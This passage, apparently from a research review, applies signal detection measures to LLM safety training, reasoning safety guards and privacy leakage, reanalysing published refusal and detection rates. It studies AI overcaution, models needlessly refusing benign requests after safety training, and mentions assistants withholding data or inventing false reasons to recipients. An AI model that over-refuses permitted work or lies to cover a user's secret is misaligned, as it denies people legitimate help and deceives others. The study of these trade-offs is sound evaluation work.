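| PSR | 0.42, +1.33 | 0.47, −0.07 | −0.09, −0.49 | 0.71, −0.17 |
| SafeRemind | 0.36, +1.05 | 0.58, −0.16 | −0.10, −0.48 | 0.82, −0.39 |
| SafePath | 0.63, +0.79 | 0.53, −0.24 | −0.11, −0.53 | 0.79, −0.36 |

The reminders made Olmo much more ready to refuse. With SafePath, its harmful compliance fell from 71% to 31% and its over-refusal rose from 21% to 49%. Its d' also rose by 0.2 to 0.3, depending on the reminder, but unequal spreads could explain the increase. A single ROC curve with a slope of 1.3 to 1.5 would pass through the points with and without each reminder, and other tasks have produced slopes of up to 1.4.

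Phi-4-Reasoning got worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones. With SafePath it refused 68% of the harmful requests and 72% of the benign ones, so its d' is below zero. This can happen because most of the harmful requests are jailbreaks written to look innocent, while most of the benign ones come from sets built to look alarming. A model that relies more on how alarming a request looks will refuse the wrong ones. Three quite different reminders also brought Phi to almost the same pair of error rates, which suggests that the wording mattered less than the act of inserting a reminder.

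All three methods push models only toward caution. PSR discards text that the model judges harmful, but not unjustified refusals. SafeRemind prompts the model to consider whether a request could be harmful, but not whether it has an ordinary explanation. A reminder that raised both possibilities would better test whether prompted reflection improves judgment.

Ri and colleagues also found that, in nearly every case, the reminders made models switch less often between refusing and complying within a trace. In Olmo, for example, switches fell from 1.4 per trace to between 0.3 and 0.6. This is some evidence that the methods don't prompt reflection as intended, though a model that reached the right verdict at once would have no need to switch.

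### Training on traces about safety

The six training methods differ in where their traces come from and what they reward. As Ri and colleagues describe them:

- STAR-1 fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples of reasoning based on a safety policy.
- SafeKey builds on STAR-1 and adds training objectives for the key sentence at which a trace turns towards a safe answer.
- R1-ACT uses 959 harmful instructions, each with a short trace that identifies the harm and stops thinking.
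- ThinkSafe has the model write its own traces, steers it towards refusal on the harmful requests, filters out unsafe answers and trains the model on the rest.
- STAIR fine-tunes the model on structured reasoning, then searches over possible traces and trains it to prefer the better ones.
- RAPO uses reinforcement learning to reward an amount of safety reasoning that suits the risk of the request.

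The table again gives d' and then c, for three of the models.

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.43, +1.34 | 0.36, +0.11 | 0.76, −0.25 |
| STAR-1 | 0.34, −0.06 | 0.48, −0.12 | 0.47, +0.81 |
| SafeKey | 0.42, +0.37 | 0.36, +0.25 | 0.31, +0.71 |
| R1-ACT | 0.13, +0.24 | 0.19, +0.18 | −0.03, +0.10 |
| ThinkSafe | 0.63, −0.18 | 0.47, 0.00 | 0.83, −0.47 |
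| STAIR | 0.02, +0.11 | 0.35, +0.11 | 0.15, −0.56 |
| RAPO | 0.78, 0.00 | −0.22, +0.03 | −0.30, −0.30 |

On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe cut harmful compliance from 87% to 31% but raised over-refusal from 6% to 45%. The model's c fell by 1.52 while its d' rose by only 0.20, and a slope of 1.14 would account for that rise. SafeKey had the opposite effect on Phi-4-Reasoning. It raised harmful compliance by five percentage points and lowered over-refusal by five, while d' stayed at 0.36, so the model only became less ready to refuse.

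Many of the other results were worse than a trade-off. In these three models, d' rose by more than 0.14 in two of the 18 combinations and fell by more than that in nine. STAIR left GPT-OSS-20B's harmful compliance unchanged and raised its over-refusal from 45% to 69%. RAPO increased both of that model's error rates, which no threshold shift could do.

GPT-OSS-20B also became far less likely to refuse after STAR-1 and SafeKey training, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 27% to more than 70%. OpenAI had already trained it to reason about safety policies, and the new traces may have overwritten some of that training. A second training run could also give somewhat different numbers, since the margin of 0.14 reflects only variation from the choice of requests.

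### Did RAPO improve Olmo's judgment?

The largest gain in d', from 0.26 to 0.93, came from RAPO on Olmo-3-7B-Think, although Ri and colleagues count this result among the trade-offs. Harmful compliance fell from 70.6% to 17.7%, while over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.9%.

Because both rates moved in the same direction, unequal spreads could explain the result. z(hit rate) changed by 1.47 and z(false-alarm rate) by 0.80, so a single curve through both points would need a slope of about 1.8. That is steeper than the slopes measured elsewhere, but two points can't rule it out.

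Other results for Olmo help a little, because three of its versions happen to have nearly the same false-alarm rate.

| Olmo-3-7B-Think with | Benign requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| SafePath reminder | 49.1% | 69.3% |
| STAR-1 training | 49.8% | 60.8% |
| RAPO training | 49.9% | 82.3% |

At equal false-alarm rates, the version with more hits discriminates better on these requests, whatever the spreads, so RAPO did better than the other two. If the SafePath reminder only moved the original model's threshold, the original model would refuse about 70% of harmful requests at this point on its curve, and RAPO raised the curve. But the reminder may have damaged discrimination, as it seems to have done in Phi. Settling this would require proper criterion sweeps of both the original model and the RAPO version.

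Even a higher curve might not mean better judgment of harm. RAPO's reinforcement learning used 300 prompts from the training half of WildJailbreak, a dataset that also supplied most of the harmful test requests but none of the benign ones, so the model could have learned to recognise the style of those jailbreaks.

RAPO also failed on Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, the two models for which Ri and colleagues had to adapt it to a different output format. They say the adaptations left the method itself unchanged, but these two failures are weaker evidence against RAPO than they seem.

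### The same methods on plainer benign requests

Over-refusal also appears on easier benign requests than the ones in that test, which were difficult by design. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained with SafePath and STAR-1. The original model refused 1.6% of benign XSTest questions, compared with 41.2% for the SafePath version and 36.4% for the STAR-1 version.

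The researchers stated some of the harmful requests outright within a text. They split each of the others into incomplete fragments and asked a neutral question, so the model had to infer the harmful aim. They counted a response as safe unless it fully served that aim.

| | Safe when harm is explicit | Safe when harm must be inferred | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
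| SafePath | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Counting safe responses as refusals gives the original model a d' of 2.73 on explicit requests. Lowering its refusal threshold until it refused 41% of the XSTest questions would have made 99% of its responses to explicit requests safe, so the perfect scores don't show better discrimination. On inferred harm, the same shift should have brought SafePath to about 94% safe and STAR-1 to about 92%. Both scored lower, STAR-1 by a wide margin.

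The comparison is rough because the harmful items are long texts and the benign ones are short questions. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the models had learned to react to alarming words, which appear in XSTest's benign questions but are often hidden in the fragments.

### Why training tends to move the threshold

Refusing more often is easy to learn, and training often rewards it. Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B has a d' of 0.43 and a c of +1.34, which means it makes the right decision 54% of the time on a balanced set of harmful and benign requests like those in the test. Moving its threshold to the midpoint, which only requires refusing more often, raises that to 59%. To gain as much without moving the threshold, the model would have to more than double its d', to about 1.0, by learning what distinguishes a disguised attack from an innocent question.

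The weighting of the reward also matters much more for a model that discriminates badly than for one that discriminates well. If training penalises a harmful answer twice as heavily as a needless refusal, the formula for the best criterion implies that a model with a d' of 0.43 should refuse 97% of harmful requests and 92% of benign ones. With the same penalties, a model with a d' of 3 should refuse 96% of harmful requests and only 10% of benign ones.

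Some rewards don't penalise needless refusals. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses one safety classifier to filter the training traces, supply the reward for reinforcement learning and judge the final answers. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so it should pass such a classifier whatever the request. The paper tests usefulness with school mathematics and general-knowledge questions, which a model could keep answering well while refusing every question about poisons.

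Several of the methods add benign requests to the training data to reduce over-refusal, but this has not consistently prevented a fall in d'. R1-ACT, which trains on harmful instructions only, lowered d' in all three models in the table. STAIR mixed 10,000 safety examples with 10,000 general ones in its first stage and still lowered d' in two of three models. Half of RAPO's prompts were benign, and it raised d' in two models and lowered it in two. ThinkSafe, which keeps helpful answers to benign requests alongside refusals of harmful ones, had the best results and did not lower d' in any of its three models. However, it also trains the model on its own text and penalises drift from the original, so the data mixture may not explain the results.

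Ri and colleagues suspect that mixing harmful and benign requests in the training data isn't enough to prevent over-refusal, probably because ordinary benign requests are too easy. A model can refuse everything that sounds dangerous and still answer requests for a recipe or a summary, so it can do well on both kinds of data without learning to tell harmful requests from those that only sound harmful. Training on benign requests that look harmful would penalise that shortcut.

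### Methods that claim a better balance

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, train a model to end each step of its reasoning by labelling it safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. Their method, R2D, uses reasoning traces for 52,000 ordinary requests from the Alpaca set and 520 harmful ones. They report that after this training, three chat models refused more of XSTest's unsafe questions and answered almost as many of the safe ones as before. That would mean the models discriminated better, at least on those questions.

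In one check, they cut the trained models' reasoning short, so that responses averaged about 30 words instead of several hundred. One type of attack succeeded against the reasoning model QwQ-32B 94% of the time before training, 7% after training with full reasoning, and 16% after training with the reasoning cut short. Most of the protection therefore came from the training and did not depend on long reasoning, although long reasoning still added some. Because the attacks involve only harmful requests, it is unclear from these results whether either part of the effect reflects better discrimination or only more caution.

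Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, take the opposite approach and try to settle the matter before any thinking starts. They had noticed that a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model gave harmful answers to 71% of StrongREJECT requests with thinking on and 3% with thinking off. (They don't give refusals of benign requests with thinking off, so the model may simply have refused more of everything.)

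PreSafe first trains a small classifier to imitate the refusals of safer models. It then attaches a temporary output to the reasoning model and trains the model so that its internal representation of a request predicts the classifier's decision. The model also learns to refuse harmful requests at once and to think as usual about benign ones. The temporary output is removed after training.

Chen and colleagues compared PreSafe with their own re-training of R2D on six reasoning models, using 500 ordinary Alpaca requests and the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Here R2D did badly, refusing between 37% and 72% of the ordinary requests. They summarise each model with an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of refusals that were justified. If H is the hit rate, FA the false-alarm rate and r the number of benign requests for each harmful one, then

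F1 = 2H / (1 + H + r × FA)

The score depends on r, which the tester chooses. The table shows the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's score at r = 1.6, the ratio Chen and colleagues used, and at two other values.

| | Harmful refused | Benign refused | d' | F1, r = 1.6 | F1, r = 10 | F1, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.0% | 4.0% | 1.34 | 48% | 39% | 13% |
| R2D | 83.7% | 38.2% | 1.28 | 68% | 30% | 4% |
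| PreSafe | 94.6% | 11.4% | 2.81 | 89% | 61% | 14% |
| A model that refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 56% | 17% | 2% |

R2D raised F1 by 20 points without improving discrimination. It only made the model more ready to refuse, with the criterion c falling from +1.08 to −0.34. If there were more than about five benign requests for each harmful one, the untrained model would have the higher F1. At the ratio in the test, even a model that refused everything would have had a higher F1 than the untrained model. F1 can rise because a model discriminates better or because its refusal threshold better suits the mix of requests, and the score alone can't show which happened.

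PreSafe, which removes the deliberation before a refusal, produced the clearest gain in discrimination of any of these methods. Its d' was 1.1 to 1.7 higher than the untrained model's in all six cases, far more than chance or a plausible slope would produce.

However, this gain is on easy requests. None of the benign ones was chosen to look harmful, so a model could do well by refusing whatever sounds dangerous. The benign refusal rates also look too high. Chen and colleagues found that untrained Qwen3-8B refused 11.8% of ordinary requests, but Ri and colleagues found that it refused only 1.1% of XSTest's alarming-sounding ones. The judge may have counted some poor answers as refusals. R2D's result is also odd because its training data covers essentially the whole Alpaca set, so it should have included the requests its models refused.

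FalseReject's training set contains about 15,000 benign requests that look harmful. Each response first distinguishes the safe and unsafe readings of the request, then answers the safe one in detail, warns about the unsafe one and closes with advice to be careful. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples plus 1,300 from FalseReject, and compared them with models fine-tuned on only the general examples. For Llama-3-8B trained to reason, adding the FalseReject examples raised the Useful Safety Rate from 38% to 100% on StrongREJECT and from 97% to 100% on FalseReject's own test.

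But that rate counts safe partial answers as successes, and this training teaches the model to give them. The added examples were all benign requests with responses that avoided outright refusal, yet scores on harmful requests rose enormously. The simplest explanation is that the model learned to give the same careful, two-sided answer to anything that sounds dangerous, which doesn't require it to tell harmful requests from benign ones.

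## Safety classifiers that reason before they label

A safety classifier, or guard, only has to label a text safe or unsafe, so it can't blur a test result with half-answers. Companies run guards alongside chat models to screen users' requests and the models' replies, and some newer guards write out their reasoning before they give the label. For a guard, a hit is an unsafe text that it flags, and a false alarm is a safe text that it flags. (Machine-learning papers call the hit rate "recall".)

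Guards also make the ROC curve much easier to trace. A guard built on a language model already ends with a one-word label, so the method based on answer-token probabilities works without a special prompt. The probability of "Unsafe" serves as the graded score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that a sampled yes-or-no verdict reduces this score to one bit, which creates many ties and discards most of the information about ranking.

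The low end of the curve matters most because nearly everything a guard screens is harmless. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts. Four models flagged 21% to 55% of the same posts, depending on the model and the examples in its prompt, and almost all the extra flags were false alarms.

### Thinking on and off at a 1% false-alarm rate

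*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compares models with thinking on and off in two tasks. In safety detection, which uses nine test sets, the model labels a request or a response as safe or unsafe. In hallucination detection, which uses examples from six datasets, the model reads a question, a retrieved document and an answer, and decides whether the document supports the answer. The signal in this second task is an unsupported answer.

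Chegini and colleagues made 19 comparisons. They tested eight general models on both tasks: two from the Llama 3 family, three from Qwen2.5, and three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled DeepSeek-R1). They also tested a Llama-3-8B guard that they had fine-tuned on about 127,000 safety examples with reasoning traces, and two existing Lynx hallucination detectors.

To turn thinking off, they gave the reasoning models an empty thought and did not prompt the ordinary models to reason. In both conditions, they wrote the start of the answer themselves, stopping just before the label, and read the model's probabilities for the two labels. With thinking on, they did this after the model finished reasoning.

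Thinking raised average accuracy in 16 of the 19 comparisons. But with the threshold set to allow at most 1% false alarms, thinking lowered the average hit rate in all 19. For the fine-tuned safety guard, thinking raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but lowered the hit rate under that 1% limit from 40.0% to 13.8%.

The second figure is lower than we would expect from the guard's own verdicts. At its default threshold of 0.5, the guard with thinking had 76.9% hits and 15.3% false alarms, which gives a d' of 0.74 + 1.02 = 1.76. With equal spreads, tightening the threshold to 1% false alarms should give a hit rate of Φ(−2.33 + 1.76), or about 28%. The guard's actual hit rate was half that. A single curve with unequal spreads would fit both points if the scores of safe texts varied about 1.4 times as much as those of unsafe ones. If the guard's scores were all exactly 0 or 1, it could get down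 to 1% false alarms only by dropping most of its flags at random, which would leave a hit rate of 5%.

These rates are averages over very different test sets, so a d' calculated from them can differ from the average of the sets' individual d' values. The table therefore repeats the calculation for each set. The prediction uses the default hit and false-alarm rates with thinking on, and assumes equal spreads.

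| Test set | Default hits, thinking on | Default false alarms, thinking on | Predicted hits at 1% | Actual hits at 1%, thinking on | Actual hits at 1%, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat requests | 88.4% | 6.7% | 64% | 27.3% | 63.0% |
| WildGuard requests | 88.3% | 7.9% | 61% | 23.7% | 60.2% |
| Aegis requests | 86.6% | 11.0% | 50% | 22.4% | 53.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation requests | 95.2% | 24.8% | 51% | 19.0% | 42.1% |
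| BeaverTails responses | 71.0% | 14.3% | 24% | 8.4% | 30.7% |
| WildGuard responses | 55.0% | 9.3% | 19% | 6.1% | 21.2% |
| SafeRLHF responses | 52.7% | 23.8% | 6% | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| HarmBench responses | 89.0% | 44.1% | 17% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| XSTest responses | 97.4% | 17.9% | 70% | 0.0% | 78.2% |

In every row, the guard with thinking kept less than half of the predicted hits, so averaging had made the shortfall look smaller than it is. Across the nine sets, the predictions average 40%, which is close to the 43% the guard achieved without thinking and far above the 12% it achieved with thinking. After thinking, the guard's verdicts seem to separate safe from unsafe texts about as well as its direct scores do, but the scores behind those verdicts are a poor guide to which flags are most likely to be right.

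These results are still limited because each test set has its own 1% threshold, whereas a guard in use needs one threshold for all inputs. The results for single sets are also noisy, because in a set with 400 safe texts, the 1% threshold depends on the four that score highest.

### Why accuracy rose anyway

The area under the whole curve fell from 0.884 to 0.855 when the fine-tuned guard reasoned before labeling, and it fell on eight of the nine test sets. A guard that ranks texts less well can still be more accurate if its default threshold is better placed.

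The clearest example is OpenAI Moderation, where thinking raised accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered the area under the curve from 0.950 to 0.921. The published rates imply that about 31% of the requests in this set are unsafe, and that without thinking the guard flagged nearly half of the safe ones. If the operator had instead raised the threshold until the guard flagged only 3% of safe requests, it would have caught 68% of the unsafe ones. That would have raised accuracy to 88%, more than thinking did, without the extra computation.

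Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning also flagged fewer texts as unsafe when it reasoned first. Without thinking, it raised 1,095 false alarms in the safety task. With thinking, it avoided 705 of these but raised 63 new ones. Its average accuracy on safety still fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, so it must also have missed many more unsafe texts. Chegini and colleagues nevertheless present the drop in false alarms as an example of how reasoning makes a model more accurate.

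### Where the curves cross

In hallucination detection, thinking often improved the curve overall but still gave worse results at the strict end. The table compares the fine-tuned safety guard with QwQ-32B on hallucinations.

| False alarms allowed | Safety guard: hits, thinking off | Safety guard: hits, thinking on | QwQ-32B, hallucinations: hits, thinking off | QwQ-32B, hallucinations: hits, thinking on |
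|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% | – | – |
| 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% | 61.6% | 62.0% |
| 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| 15% | – | – | 77.4% | 84.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.884 | 0.855 | 0.889 | 0.921 |

QwQ-32B's two curves cross at about 3% false alarms. An operator who can afford 1% should turn thinking off, and one who can afford 15% should turn it on. Neither condition "discriminates better" without a false-alarm rate attached, and the full area would point the first operator to the wrong choice. (A partial area up to the affordable rate would not.)

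The safety guard's average curves don't cross at any of the published rates. Extrapolating them as straight lines on the z scale suggests they cross at a false-alarm rate of around 20%. On two of the nine sets, Aegis and the WildGuard responses, the curves had already crossed by 5%, with thinking ahead.

Thinking helped most on tasks where the model could learn very little from a quick look. DROP asks for reasoning over several facts in a passage, and FinanceBench is about financial documents. Without thinking, QwQ-32B was not far above chance on DROP, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.58. Thinking raised the area to 0.83 on DROP, and from 0.68 to 0.92 on FinanceBench. These gains in discrimination fit the idea that thinking can bring in new evidence. Yet at a 1% false-alarm rate, thinking did not raise the hit rate on DROP, which was 7.0% without it and 6.4% with it.

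CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, is the clearest exception. At 1% false alarms, thinking raised QwQ-32B's hits from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to an exceptionally low default false-alarm rate of 2.4%. That rate was already close to the 1% target, so the model's poor ranking did little damage. Lynx-8B's results support that explanation. Its default false-alarm rate on CovidQA was 4.2%, and thinking reduced its hits at 1% false alarms (57.4% against 68.8%) but increased them at 3% (93.6% against 75.0%). A guard that thinks seems to work well near its default false-alarm rate and poorly far below it.

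### Confidence that climbs during the reasoning

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to polarised confidence. When the safety guard reasoned first, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for texts it misclassified. Without reasoning, more of its scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and its errors tended to have less confident scores.

To see how false alarms develop, researchers cut reasoning traces after every token and read the label probabilities at each cut. In one example, a user asks for a script for a 60-second YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The probability of "unsafe" starts at 9%. The trace then includes a remark that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams and get-rich-quick schemes, and by the end the probability is 99%. When the researchers averaged many such false alarms, confidence rose in the same way on every dataset they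 plotted.

That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only false alarms. A football team's average chance of winning would also climb to 100% if plotted only for the matches it won. A fair comparison would also plot the correctly flagged texts. The final scores are better evidence because they cover both right and wrong verdicts.

The hit rate at 1% false alarms depends only on the order in which the guard ranks the texts, so polarised scores alone would not lower it. If thinking turned every 0.6 into 0.99 and every 0.7 into 0.995, the order would stay the same and an operator could set the threshold at 0.993. Na (2026) makes this point about a similar result in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* Since the hit rate did fall, the order must have changed, and no rescaling of the scores can restore it.

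However, rounding may account for some of the loss. On HarmBench, the fine-tuned guard with thinking caught only 0.4% of the unsafe responses at a 5% false alarm rate, while random flagging would catch about 5%. Either the guard gave its highest scores mostly to safe responses, or so many scores were tied near 1 that no threshold gave a false alarm rate close to 5%. Reporting the number of ties, or keeping the scores at higher numerical precision, would show which explanation is right.

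Guards that don't reason can also be overconfident. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard, which labels directly, ranked unsafe texts well but made many errors with more than 90% confidence. So a tester can't infer poor ranking from overconfident errors, and has to measure ranking and overconfidence separately.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, suggest how the order gets lost. They asked models to score the quality of answers from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability of each score. When a model reasons first, it commits to one line of argument, and much of its initial uncertainty disappears. With GPT-4o, the average standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1.

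They then used the scores to pick the better of two answers. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B was right 79.3% of the time when they used the mean of its score distribution and 72.2% when they used only the most likely score. With reasoning, the figures fell to 72.7% and 69.6%. Reasoning therefore reduced the accuracy of the mean much more than that of the most likely score. But it helped the smaller models compare two answers directly, which was a harder task for them.

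### Remedies

If the direct score still contains the ranking that thinking destroys, combining the two should help. Chegini and colleagues averaged the scores from thinking on and thinking off with equal weight. The conference version of their paper, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), gives the results for QwQ-32B on hallucinations:

| | Thinking off | Thinking on | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
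| Accuracy | 81.4% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| Hits at 1% false alarms | 51.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Hits at 1% false alarms, CovidQA only | 26.6% | 70.6% | 79.2% |

This works because, if the score after thinking is nearly always 0 or 1, it divides the texts into two groups, and the direct score then ranks the texts within each group. Most texts flagged at a strict threshold will be ones that both methods score highly.

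Averaging the scores with and without thinking helped much less on safety. For the five ordinary models, the average's hit rate at 1% false alarms was between 3 percentage points lower and about 1 point higher than with thinking off alone. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, had a hit rate of 36.1% without thinking, 24.1% with it and 33.0% with the average. An operator would therefore pay for the reasoning and get nearly the same trade-off between hits and false alarms as without it. We would expect this if thinking about safety labels adds little evidence that the direct score lacks.

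As another remedy, Chegini and colleagues told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain. With thinking on, a 90% requirement raised QwQ-32B's detection rate on ToxicChat at a 1% false-alarm rate from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. Both models still did better overall with thinking off.

The instruction must have changed the ranking, not just the criterion, because moving along a curve can't change the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Perhaps it made the model consider its uncertainty in the trace. Other small changes of wording also had large effects. With thinking on, QwQ-32B's average hit rate at 1% false alarms was 16.8% instead of 8.1% when the prompt asked for a confidence figure along with the label. Both rates were still measured from the label probabilities. With thinking off, the hit rate barely differed (30.6% and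 31.7%).

The confidence figures themselves made poor scores.

| QwQ-32B, safety, hits at 1% false alarms | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Score from label probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Score from the model's stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Stated confidence gave no hits on several test sets. Stated confidence and label probabilities ranked texts similarly overall, with average correlations above 0.8. But models tend to state their confidence in only a few round numbers, so many texts tie and the operator can't set a fine threshold. Thinking improved stated confidence, but not enough to match label probabilities without thinking.

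### Tests from 2026

Later work supports the strict-threshold result but not the gain in accuracy. The conference version of *Reasoning's Razor* adds a check that the choice of label words doesn't explain the loss at strict thresholds. With "SAFE" and "UNSAFE" as labels, Qwen2.5-32B's hit rate on ToxicChat at a 1% false-alarm rate was 49.7% without thinking and 36.7% with it. With lower-case labels, the hit rates were 54.1% and 40.6%.

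Na trained the same small Llama model twice on the same examples, once to write reasoning before its labels and once to give only the labels. Average F1 over three training runs was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned their guard on examples with reasoning, so its default threshold may have been wrong for direct answers. Na's label-only model avoided that problem, and reasoning gave no advantage over it.

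At a 1% false alarm rate, Na's reasoning guard had a hit rate of 10.1%, compared with 44.8% for a guard that doesn't reason. This comparison is less controlled than the one for F1, because the guard that doesn't reason was a different kind of model, a small text encoder with 395 million parameters. The result still agrees with the drop from 40.0% to 13.8% in *Reasoning's Razor*, where the starting model was the same.

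Na also found that the reasoning seldom changes the verdict. Sampling new reasoning and taking a majority vote changed it for only about 5% of texts. A probe on the hidden states gave an average confidence of about 0.67 that a text was harmful, both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. This average can stay level while individual scores move towards 0 or 1, so the result need not conflict with the rising confidence in *Reasoning's Razor*. If new samples rarely change the verdict, averaging the scores of several traces probably won't restore much of the ranking either.

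A later study, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), extends the comparison to guards that read images as well as text. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of its scores as 0 or 1, and when limited to 1% false alarms, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard without reasoning was slightly better at judging responses (an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6) but worse at judging requests (75.9 against 78.7). Most of the deficit on requests came from two sets of images, which Na suspects was due to poor image recognition. The two guards also started from different models, so these differences can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

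Thinking can even lower performance at the default threshold. In *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark whose rules change from case to case, switching on thinking lowered DeepSeek-v3.1's F1 from 0.57 to 0.47 and also lowered GLM-4.5's. *GMP* suggests that the models may have reasoned themselves out of applying the rules literally. Because F1 depends on the threshold, a threshold shift could also explain the drops.

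Some developers now build guards that reason in internal vectors instead of written text. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that this cuts the tokens used for reasoning by a factor of 82 to 167, with an average F1 of 84.9 for its larger version. Without written reasoning, a guard might keep more of its initial uncertainty, and so more of its ability to rank harmful inputs above harmless ones. F1 can't test this because it measures performance at a single threshold. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which describes a similar guard, adds false-positive and false-negative rates, but also at only one threshold for each test set. Comparing hit rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, with the internal reasoning on and off, would show whether the guard keeps that ability when it reasons.

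## Privacy: withholding the right data or withholding more data

A guard only labels texts, but a personal assistant has to decide which of its user's data to pass on. An assistant booking a medical appointment should tell the clinic its user's age and medication, but one booking a restaurant table should share neither. Withholding data that should be withheld is a hit, and sharing it is a miss, or a leak. Withholding data that should be shared is a false alarm. A falling leak rate is therefore as ambiguous as a rising refusal rate. A lower c here means that the assistant withholds data more readily.

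### What makes a disclosure wrong

Many privacy tests are based on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Say Something Else*, the theory treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information within a social setting, not as secrecy. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who is involved, the kind of information, and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, it may be fine to tell a close friend something that a manager shouldn't hear.

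A tester can use the same item of data in a case where the model should share it and one where the model should withhold it. Requests for the user's age from a doctor and from a restaurant form a matched pair, and a model can't get both right just by rating how sensitive age is. But people often disagree about what violates privacy, which limits how high d' can go, as it does for disputed harmful requests.

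Withholding and sharing are also not the only choices. Suppose a user has a second job interview and asks an assistant to write to their manager for time off. The assistant can leave out the reason, give a vaguer one or invent another. Xiao and colleagues tested these strategies with seven models in 792 scenarios, and had a simulated recipient ask two ordinary follow-up questions. The questions raised the rate at which an observer could guess the exact secret by 11.8 percentage points when the assistant had been vague, 8.3 when it had left the matter out and 3.9 when it had invented something. A hit rate measured on a single message can therefore be too high. (Inventing a reason came out best overall, but it means lying to the recipient, and the score for usefulness did not penalise that.)

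### Reasoning models compared with plain ones

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful data for separating discrimination from caution. It rebuilds AirGapAgent, an unreleased benchmark, from its published description. The rebuilt benchmark has 20 synthetic user profiles, each with 26 fields, from name and social security number to allergies and favourite food. Each of its 4,160 prompts gives the model a whole profile, one of eight scenarios, and a request for one field. The model should share the field only if the task needs it.

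They tested five plain chat models and eight related models trained to reason. They also prompted the plain models to reason before answering. Their utility score is the percentage of appropriate fields that a model shared, so the false-alarm rate is 100% minus this score. Their privacy score is the percentage of examples without an inappropriate leak, which serves as the hit rate in the table. Each cell gives d' and then c.

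| Family | Plain model | Plain model, prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.10, +0.19 | 1.47, +0.35 | 1.62, +0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.31, −0.90 | 2.25, −0.35 | 2.26, −0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.75, −0.41 | 1.89, −0.53 | 2.09, −0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.77, −0.76 | 1.92, −0.68 | R1 distillation: 2.11, −0.35 |
| | | | QwQ: 1.97, −0.14 |
| | | | s1: 1.82, −0.17 |
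| | | | s1.1: 1.55, +0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 1.53, −0.79 | 1.68, −1.48 | 1.92, −0.68 |

The two versions of Llama 3.3 70B differ almost entirely in their threshold for withholding data. The plain model withheld 98% of the data it should have withheld, but also 40% of the data it should have shared. For the version trained to reason, these figures were 89% and 15%. That version looks worse on privacy alone, with more than five times as many leaks, but it discriminates about equally well and shares data much more readily.

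All eight models trained to reason had a higher c than their non-reasoning counterparts, meaning a stronger bias toward sharing. Six also had a higher d'. The gain in d' was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.52, and negligible for s1.

All four reasoning models based on Qwen 2.5 32B leaked more than the plain model, but three of them also had a higher d'. Those three leaked more because they shared more data overall, and most of the extra sharing was correct. Only s1.1 seems to have discriminated worse. This changes the interpretation of one of the paper's main findings, because Green and colleagues take such drops in privacy as a sign that reasoning can worsen a model's understanding of what is appropriate to share.

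*Loose Lips* (2026), which tests agents in six-turn conversations, shows a similar pattern. Models that completed more of the task also leaked more, and the Llama models completed the least and leaked the least. Most of the Qwen reasoning variants leaked more than their non-thinking counterparts, though the 4-billion-parameter pair was an exception. Differences in readiness to share would produce these results, but differences in ability could also contribute.

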